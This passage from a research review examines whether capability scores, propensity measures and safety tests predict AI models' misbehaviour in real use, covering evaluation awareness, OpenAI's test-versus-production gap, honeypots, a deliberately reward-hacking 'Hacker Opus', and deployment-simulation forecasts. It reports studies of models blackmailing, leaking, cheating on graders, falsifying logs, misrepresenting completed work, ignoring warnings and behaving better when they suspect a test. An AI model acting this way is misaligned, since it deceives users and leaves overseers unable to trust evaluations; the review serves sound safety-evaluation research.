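To see how strongly such differences are associated with the company, Wang and colleagues removed the part of each model's safety rank that its capability predicted, then compared what was left across 33 models from seven companies. Differences between companies accounted for 51% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 67% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These figures are too high, because dividing the models into seven random groups would account for about 19% on average. After adjustment for the number of groups, the shares were 34% and 57%. When one company at a time was left out, the first adjusted share ranged from 27% to 39% and the second from 41% to 69%.

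A buyer of these models would therefore have learned more about how likely they were to blackmail or leak from the company's name than from the exam scores. That doesn't show that the company caused the difference. MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows, so part of the apparent company effect may come from differences in skill at acting as an agent, which neither exam measures. A company's record can also go out of date quickly, as it did when Anthropic changed its safety training and its models stopped blackmailing in this test. A company releasing its first model has no record to judge by.

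### Popularity, size and refusals

Exam questions may be the wrong measure of capability. Sehwag and colleagues used a different one for the 12 models they tested on PropensityBench, where the permitted tool always fails and a forbidden, harmful one works. They took each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between this rating and safety (100 minus the percentage of scenarios in which the model chose the harmful tool) was about 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. It was calculated from the scores themselves, not their ranks. The caption of the paper's chart could be read as giving the opposite sign, but a correlation this close to zero means little whether it is positive or negative.

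Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. That is the best reading of their figure, but 12 models are too few to establish it. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to +0.6, so a moderate relation in either direction is possible.

Knowing the rule didn't predict following it either. When asked, the models said in more than 99% of cases on average that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool. Under pressure, the same models used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios. A test of how well the models knew the safety policy could not have separated the best from the worst, because nearly all of them would have got full marks.

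Models' behaviour in one version of the test predicted their behaviour in another much better than capability scores did. The paper lists each model's rate of harmful choices when the harmful tool had an alarming name and when it had an innocent one. The two rankings of the 12 models correlate at ρ = 0.93, even though the average rate rose from 46.9% with alarming names to 64.2% with innocent ones. A tester who had used only the alarming names would have identified the worst models fairly well but underestimated how often they misbehave.

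The models' behaviour without pressure predicted their behaviour under pressure less well (ρ = 0.64). Part of this correlation is built in, because a model that chose the harmful tool before any pressure also counted as having chosen it in the full run. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest rate of choosing the harmful tool without pressure (3.7%) but the second-highest with it (77.8%).

In Wang and colleagues' data, too, a behavioural test predicted results on a closely related test. After adjusting for capability, they found that AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 (interval +0.17 to +0.97) with resistance to jailbreaks. One would hope for this, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. But AgentHarm scores correlated at only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. A model's tendency to refuse users' harmful requests may be largely separate from its tendency to avoid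 harming someone on its own initiative, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

Another study found a similar gap between refusing requests and keeping rules. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* describes ASTRA, a test published in December 2025 by researchers at the software company Intuit. They tested 13 open models in ten simulated jobs, including coding assistance, printer management and flying a delivery drone. Each job had its own tools and rules about what the agent must not do, and the researchers tried to make the agent break those rules. Some attacks came directly from the user, while others hid instructions in a tool's output.

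The best models scored about 0.88 to 0.89 for keeping to the rules, and a few of the smallest scored below 0.40. Size did not predict the score, though, since some small models did well and some large ones did poorly. Size is only a rough measure of capability, because a recent small model can outperform an older large one, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a bigger model will be easier to control.

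The ASTRA researchers also compared rule-keeping with the models' resistance to general jailbreak prompts and found a weak negative correlation. Itay Hazan, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that the two abilities are not inherently contradictory and that some models did badly at both. He suggested that heavy training on one kind of safety may erode another, but called this "only an assumption". Rule-keeping by agents correlated moderately with scores on a test of how well models follow policies in ordinary chat. This fits the other studies, in which a test predicts best when it resembles the situation of interest.

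### What capability scores do predict

Despite the weak correlations so far, benchmark scores do predict something beyond the benchmark. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, report one of the strongest relations in this literature. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets and put each question to nine open models in 24 ways. They reworded the questions, changed the worked examples in the prompt, added noise, and varied the setting that controls how random the model's output is. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

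A model's average performance on a dataset accounted for 92.4% of the variance in its consistency. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that the models had to label as positive or negative, performance was between 95% and 97%, and the models were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. This is more than high scores alone would produce. If a model had an independent 96% chance of being right each time, it would get all 24 versions right only about 38% of the time:

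0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

The real models were much more consistent than that, which suggests that if they could classify a review in one form, they could usually classify it easily in any form.

The 92.4% figure reflects differences between easy and hard datasets as well as differences between models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency depends mainly on how well a model has mastered the particular task, and much less on how steady the model is in general. The figure is therefore more useful for deciding which jobs to give a model than for choosing between two models with similar scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored within a point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The study covered only classification tasks and no closed models.

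*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared prompts instead of models. Prompts that gave better results on average also gave steadier results when their style changed. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, found that the strongest commercial models did better than open models on average but lost about as many points when the researchers altered the input. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was fairly robust to padding in the prompt, but added context and changes to individual words lowered its scores about as much as they lowered those of open models. Paraphrases by a language model lowered scores only slightly and sometimes raised those of open models. Both findings can be true, since a model may be very steady on tasks it does well and still lose points on harder ones.

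Capability results can also help predict success on new kinds of tasks if they include more than an average score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) does this with ability profiles, using more than 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales of ability and knowledge, from 0 to above 5. The researchers then give the questions to the model being tested and record how its success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives its level of ability on each scale. To predict its result on a new question, they rate the question's demands and compare them with those levels. This partly addresses the complaint that a benchmark average reduces a curve to one number.

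All this evidence, like the accuracy trends among image classifiers, concerns success at tasks that still have a right answer. When a task has no legitimate answer, an ability profile could correctly predict that every model will fail to produce one, but it would not distinguish a model that reports the failure from a model that invents a result.

Capability data can help somewhat if the tester counts "this cannot be answered" as the right answer, because the tester can then rate how much skill it takes to notice that the question is unanswerable. But a model may notice this and carry on anyway, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in the simulated shop. Predicting that requires measuring what the model tends to do.

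### A formula for propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose such a measure, and Romero and colleagues later built their battery of 28 propensities on it. They start from a standard formula for ability in educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance of success is 50% when θ equals b, and it never falls as ability increases.

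A propensity works differently because a model can have too much of it or too little. A model that is too ready to answer will invent things, while one that is too cautious will refuse questions it could have answered. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Between them lies the "ideal band", the range of propensity in which a model is likely to succeed. The formula multiplies two of the standard curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

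P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

In this formula, θ is the model's propensity and r is half the width of the band. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow it is. The slope a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow bands and keeps the chance of success close to 50% at each limit. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

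GPT-4.1 estimates the limits by reading each question alongside a written guide that describes levels from −3 to +3, with examples of each. In one example question, the model being tested chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payout, at $15. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. An extremely reckless model may choose the chance of $500, and one that is even moderately cautious may choose the certain $10.

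To estimate a model's θ, the researchers give it about 250 questions with known bands and find the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. They keep the questions easy so that wrong answers reflect the model's tendencies and not a lack of skill.

The formula shows how two models can tie on sound material and separate on broken material. Suppose the propensity is readiness to answer without enough information, and give a the value 1. Take an answerable question with a band from −1 to 3, and an unanswerable one, where the right response is to say so, with a band from −3 to 1. (These bands are invented.) In both cases r is 2, a′ is e^0.5 or about 1.65, and σ(a′r)² is about 0.93. A bold model with θ = 2 then has this chance of success on the unanswerable question:

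σ(1.65 × 5) × σ(1.65 × −1) / 0.93 ≈ 1.00 × 0.16 / 0.93 ≈ 0.17

The same calculation gives the other three values in the table.

| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate model (θ = 0) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bold model (θ = 2) | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The two models in this example have the same ability, and both would score 90% on a benchmark made only of answerable questions. If half the questions were unanswerable, the moderate model would still score 90%, but the bold one would score about 53%.

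### How much the prediction improves

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve models. Ten of the models came from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The propensities were readiness to answer without knowledge, aversion to risk, introversion, and a preference for red over blue. The colour preference is useful mainly because it has no connection with skill.

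To check that the formula measures something real, they instructed each model to behave in a more or less biased way, in seven steps from −3 to +3. In most cases the measured propensity closely followed the instructed level, with a correlation of at least 0.9. However, Nemotron and GPT-4o barely or only partly followed instructions about introversion, and Llama 3.2 stayed cautious about answering even when told to be bold. Without instructions, the models' aversion to risk ranged from −2.79 for Llama 3.2 to +1.10 for a distilled DeepSeek model.

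The researchers then asked whether propensity improves predictions on other questions. They used 360 questions with passages, half of which did not contain the answer. They trained a separate program for each model at each of three levels of instructed boldness to predict which questions the model would get right. One version used only the 18 ability demands of each question. Another also used the question's demand on readiness to answer, and a third used all four propensities.

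The predictions were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. With ability demands alone, the average scores at the three levels of boldness were 0.67 to 0.69. Adding the demand on readiness to answer raised these averages by just under 0.02, but the effect varied between models. With bold instructions, the score rose from 0.815 to 0.864 for Gemma 3 but fell from 0.633 to 0.613 for GPT-4o.

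They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including questions from the American admissions tests SAT and LSAT. When the program had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.0015, indistinguishable from chance. When one whole benchmark was new to the program, the gain was 0.019, which appeared in 10 of 12 models and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0068). Adding propensities helped most on unfamiliar material, which is the more useful case, but the gain there amounts to ranking only about two more pairs in every hundred correctly.

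Neither that gain nor its small size is strong evidence about how well behaviour on broken tasks can be forecast. The extra information was a description of each question, not the model's measured θ, so the experiment did not directly test whether a propensity score from one benchmark predicts a model's results on another. The program also learned from the model's own earlier successes and failures, so its predictions for the half-unanswerable set relied on somebody having already tested the model on unanswerable questions. The six existing benchmarks consist of ordinary exam-style questions, where ability probably matters most. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks for agents, but they leave that for future work.

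## Checking whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use

A test of how models behave when a task breaks down can predict their results on a similar test fairly well. But both tests may mispredict behaviour in real use in the same way, because a deliberately broken task is an odd situation. An agent that finds its permitted tool disabled, a forbidden one working and an e-mail urging it to hurry may conclude that somebody arranged this. If it then behaves differently from how it would in real use, the measured rate will be wrong, and more runs won't correct it.

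A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, points out that a model may behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. A second model can search it for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked such remarks through part of the training of the reasoning model o3 (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. The share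 stayed at zero on capability tests.

However, a model can recognise a test without saying so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked metagaming, their broader term for reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the work. In a test that tempts an agent to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest logs for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. During training, the model also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to whoever might be checking. The researchers spotted this only through extensive manual reading, so a search for obvious phrases would have missed some of the remarks.

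Another method is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. But all the models labelled too many transcripts as tests, and sometimes the question itself gave them a hint. A model that can classify a transcript when asked may also never make that distinction while working on a task.

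Needham and colleagues also asked models what the tests were for, which was a harder question. Without being told that a transcript was a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose 84% of the time when choosing from a list, but only about half the time when answering in its own words.

In a third method, researchers train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked to some extent in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (guessing would score 0.5). A probe can work even when the model writes nothing, but it can also pick up a difference that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, such as test prompts being tidier than real ones.

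Anthropic tries to determine whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method used in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

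cheema complains that the system card says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. A reader who learns that awareness affected 43% of transcripts still can't tell whether the published rate of misbehaviour is too low or too high. The same problem arises with all these methods. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and having an internal representation that researchers can manipulate may vary partly independently. To find out whether a test result carries over, somebody has to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in real use.

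### OpenAI's comparison with real use

The most direct comparison so far is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which OpenAI published on 3 November. Hsu and Arnesen studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. They define the evaluation-production gap as the difference between a model's performance in the test and its performance on real decisions that depend on a comparable distinction.

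Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Hsu and Arnesen ran six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it.

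The models evidently recognised the test much of the time. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, their reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated. The same statement appeared in 4.6% to 23.5% of the production cases, where it was presumably false. Those production rates are far higher than the one Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported in March, when a manual check confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of Codex conversations. The two studies may have used different models and counting methods. Hsu and Arnesen also studied moments just after an agent had met a warning or an obstacle, when a situation is most likely to look like a test.

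The models' success depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they inferred the opposite purpose, resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

The agent could mistake a genuine warning for an attacker's instruction because both can reach it as text in a file. If it thinks it should be resisting planted instructions, it has a reason to ignore a line telling it to stop. Some of the failures may therefore have been misplaced caution, although the agent still ignored a genuine warning.

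These percentages alone don't show that the guess caused the behaviour. An unclear warning, for example, might make an agent more likely both to misread the test and to carry on. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment that varied what the agent was told about the test. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it substantially. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose can change behaviour in this test.

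It is less clear how much of the gap those beliefs explain. The models that most often stated an incorrect purpose had the largest gaps, as one would expect if wrong guesses were responsible. But if every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the right guess, the overall success rate would have risen by only about 15 points, less than half of the largest gap. The paper also cautions that six models are too few for firm conclusions and that test cases could be matched to real ones only approximately. If the warnings in Codex were clearer than those in the test, for instance, the models would have done better in production whatever they believed.

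The test was still useful for comparing models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the models that scored better on it also tended to do better in production. A buyer could therefore have used it to choose between the six models, but not to estimate how often any of them would ignore a warning in production. A developer could raise a model's score by making the model better at guessing what the test is for, which might not help real users.

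### Models that behave better when they suspect a test

There is also evidence for the more familiar concern that models behave better when they think they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far less often when it concluded it was being tested, but that comparison was uncontrolled. Later experiments have tried to change models' awareness of being tested directly.

One way to check is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the network's internal activity while the model works. In a system card quoted by Ivanov, Anthropic reports that after it weakened a pattern that distinguishes a test from a conversation, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites a similar result from tests for scheming, where explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions and removing that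 reasoning could increase them. The extra misbehaviour could come partly from side effects that steering may have, but it is still a reason to doubt the original low rate.

In a simpler experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test environment that deliberately offers an agent a way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

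This fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation had no significant effect, because peralice's sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures. If the effect is real, it appeared within a single release, so finding no effect in one version of a model doesn't rule it out in the next.

Fable 5.2 also did very well on the rest of peralice's unfinished benchmark. Its cheating rate was near zero in almost every environment and averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 cheated on a task from an existing public benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. It seems to have improved mainly on traps it could recognise, so a company that had tested it only on honeypots would have overestimated its honesty.

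Not every model responds this way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how readily they complied depending on the setting they thought they were in. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of being evaluated had only a limited effect on their behaviour.

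### When awareness makes behaviour worse

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran Gemini in three public test environments and had a language model read its full reasoning for signs that it thought the situation was contrived. They then sorted the runs with such signs by what Gemini thought was going on. It behaved unethically less often when it thought it was facing a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation in which it should play along. These differences largely cancelled out, so its overall rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower in the runs where it clearly recognised that the scenario was artificial.

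All three environments break the task. In one, a clinic must pass an audit that requires complete patient records, but some of the data are missing. The agent can invent the data or let the clinic fail. In another, the agent has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the "higher" or "lower" hints are wrong. About ten guesses would be enough with reliable hints, but a standard calculation from information theory gives about 80 for hints this unreliable, so an honest agent will rarely succeed. The agent can cheat by opening the file that contains the number. Gemini cheated somewhat less when told that it could give up, but it still cheated often.

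The third environment is a version of the blackmail scenario. Gemini wrote that the affair, the deadline and the chief executive's ten-hour flight made "a classic puzzle setup", and that blackmail was undeniably the solution. The designers had added such details to rule out harmless options, but Gemini treated them as clues to the intended answer. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' objection that the scenario was too contrived.

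The Google DeepMind researchers say they have no direct evidence of cause. Gemini might misbehave because it treats contrived situations as puzzles, or something else might cause both the puzzle-solving and the misbehaviour. The researchers also don't dismiss the bad results as false alarms. A model that readily starts solving a puzzle when the situation calls for judgement might do the same in actual use if a real problem looked like a puzzle.

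*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also distinguishes between kinds of awareness. It examined how the open model Qwen3-32B responded to FORTRESS, a set of requests that test whether a model will help with dangerous things. Sometimes the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. According to the abstract, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case, depending on how the researchers steered it.

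The evidence on cause is harder to interpret. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), the researchers took responses in which the model had not mentioned a test and inserted a remark about either safety or capability at the start of its reasoning. According to the abstract, 10 of 11 such remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction. But the shifts in the detailed results run against the correlation. Compared with a neutral remark about being tested, all six safety remarks raised compliance, by 1.4 to 12.9 points, and four of the five capability remarks lowered it, by 2.3 to 10.0 points. The wording of the model's own reasoning predicts its behaviour, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that the wording causes it.

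The result also complicates attempts to suppress evaluation awareness. Under one steering setting, the share of test-aware responses that mentioned safety fell from 43.9% to 19.4%, and the difference in compliance between those that mentioned safety and those that didn't grew from 32 points to 45. A tester who reported only how much steering had reduced awareness would miss this change in the makeup of the test-aware responses.

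These findings are consistent with one another if the rate of misbehaviour in a test is an average over what the model concludes:

rate in the test = Σ (share of runs with conclusion k × rate of misbehaviour given k)

The table gives an invented example in which both models would misbehave on 10% of real broken tasks if they took them all to be real.

| What the model concludes | Misbehaviour in such runs | Share of model A's test runs | Share of model B's test runs |
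|---|---|---|---|
| This is real work | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| This is a safety test | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| This is a puzzle | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| **Rate in the test** | | **8.2%** | **27.2%** |

Both models suspect they are being tested in 70% of runs, so a measure of evaluation awareness would not separate them. But the rate measured in the test is slightly below A's rate in real use and nearly three times B's. This calculation assumes that a model's conclusion about the test's purpose causes its behaviour, which Hsu and Arnesen's experiment supports for one test. So a tester can't treat a test result as a worst case or a best case without knowing what the model thought the test was for.

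### What a clean assessment rules out

Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that the detection rate of alignment assessments is poorly established. The detection rate is how often an assessment would catch a misaligned model if it were given one. Without it, a clean result is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a probability p that a model is misaligned in some serious way, the assessment catches such models with probability d, and it never flags a sound one. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned is

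p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20%, a clean result from an assessment that catches 90% of such models lowers the probability to about 2%. If the assessment catches half of them, the probability is still 11%. If it catches one in ten, the probability is 18%, and the company has learned almost nothing from the result.

Evaluation awareness can lower d without anyone noticing. According to the passage that Ivanov quotes, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of a Claude model. But because the model said so often that it was being tested, Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

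To estimate d, researchers need models they already know are misaligned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an example from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed in ways that rewarded cheating. This "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would help with such things only when the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

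Assessors would therefore have missed the fault in Hacker Opus if they had used only ordinary harmful requests, but would have caught it if they had also included the same requests with a visible grader. We can't estimate a general detection rate from one model with a fault that its makers put there. But repeating the exercise with many kinds of fault would at least show which ones an assessment tends to miss.

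### Checks a tester can make

The best check is to find real cases that match the test, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A company with a summariser could search its logs for files that arrived empty or cut short and see what the model wrote. The real cases should call for the same decision as the test cases, and the tester should score both by the same rule. The search also has to find cases in which the model behaved well, because a collection of complaints can show that a failure happens but not how often.

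A useful comparison needs a fair number of cases. With 200 cases from the test and 200 from real use, and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way. Samples of that size would be barely enough to detect the smallest of the six gaps that Hsu and Arnesen found.

Outside researchers usually lack access to company logs, but some real sessions are public. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding agent sessions from a public dataset and from the traffic of the paper's publisher, Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. A tester could build realistic test cases from these sessions, roughly 170 of each kind. OpenAI also notes, in a post on evaluation by outsiders, that evidence from real conversations is less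 affected by models changing their behaviour when they are tested.

Developers can also turn real failures into tests, as OpenAI did after incidents with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, although this is the company's own account.

An easier check is to run the test several times and vary what the model is told about its purpose. The tester says nothing about the purpose in one version, says only that this is an evaluation in another, gives the true purpose in a third, and gives a plausible false purpose in a fourth. For example, if a summariser is asked to summarise a report that wasn't attached, the true purpose might be to measure whether it admits the report is missing, and the false one to measure how fluently it writes. If the behaviour appears at similar rates in all four versions, the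 result probably doesn't depend much on what the model guesses about the purpose. If the rates differ widely, the tester should report the range and not rely on the first figure.

The version that states the true purpose is closer to a capability test and should not stand in for real use, because stating the purpose practically amounts to an instruction. A model that still invents a summary after reading it may be unable to detect that the report is missing, while one that improves sharply could already detect this.

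Finally, testers can remove clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI lists clues such as inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. If a server refuses access to a file, for example, it should use the wording of a real server and refuse again when the agent retries. A folder that lists a 40-page report should not later contain a two-line file with the same name, unless that mismatch is the fault being tested. Even deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model, has this problem, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses.

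Anthropic builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also says that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Testers can look for obvious problems by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during a test with how often it does so in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for the new language model Beam and finds similar rates, except in its jailbreak test. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so similar rates don't prove that the test was convincing. Testers also need to repeat the comparison for each new model, because an environment that convinced earlier models may look artificial to a newer one.

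## Forecasting misbehaviour rates before release and scoring the forecast

Comparing a test with real use requires logs from a model that people already use. A developer has no such logs for a model it is about to release, but it does have conversations with the previous model. In June 2026, OpenAI published deployment simulation, a method that uses these conversations to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report how accurate its forecasts were.

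### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each kind they want to track, the researchers write fixed instructions for a grader, another language model that labels the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the resulting rate with the forecast.

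Suppose a user pasted in half an article and asked for a summary. In the simulation, the new model receives the same half, and the grader can check whether the model invents the rest. Nobody has to design broken tasks like this one, because real conversations already contain them, in roughly the proportions in which users produce them. The forecast therefore reflects both how often tasks break and how the model behaves when they do. But a developer who expects a different mix of breaks has to sort the conversations by kind of break before adjusting the forecast.

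The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty that a model might use to cover up a broken task, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it has not done.

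For technical reasons, the researchers left out conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore don't cover cases where a user uploads an empty report and asks for a summary.

The simulation largely avoided models recognising a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests.

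### How the forecasts compared with what happened

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI already estimated this with a set of hard prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts covered nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7.

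The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these results as 92% for the simulation and 54% for the hard prompts, but both percentages come from only 13 cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model ever failed the extremism prompts, so the forecast based on them was no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7.

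The researchers also compared the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Correlation also ignores any constant bias, so it would be 1 even if every forecast were a third of the real rate.

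Whether the simulation beats that simple forecast was the first hypothesis the researchers registered for GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, improved the simulation, and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They scored each forecast by

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q is the share of real replies that the grader flagged. Lower is better, and the loss is smallest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as support). There was therefore no evidence of an overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

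The table shows five of the categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

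The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common. In the overall score, this error almost exactly offsets the gain from the tools forecast. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

The comparison was also sensitive to one wrong number. In the April version, the researchers entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was and gave a more promising p-value of 0.20.

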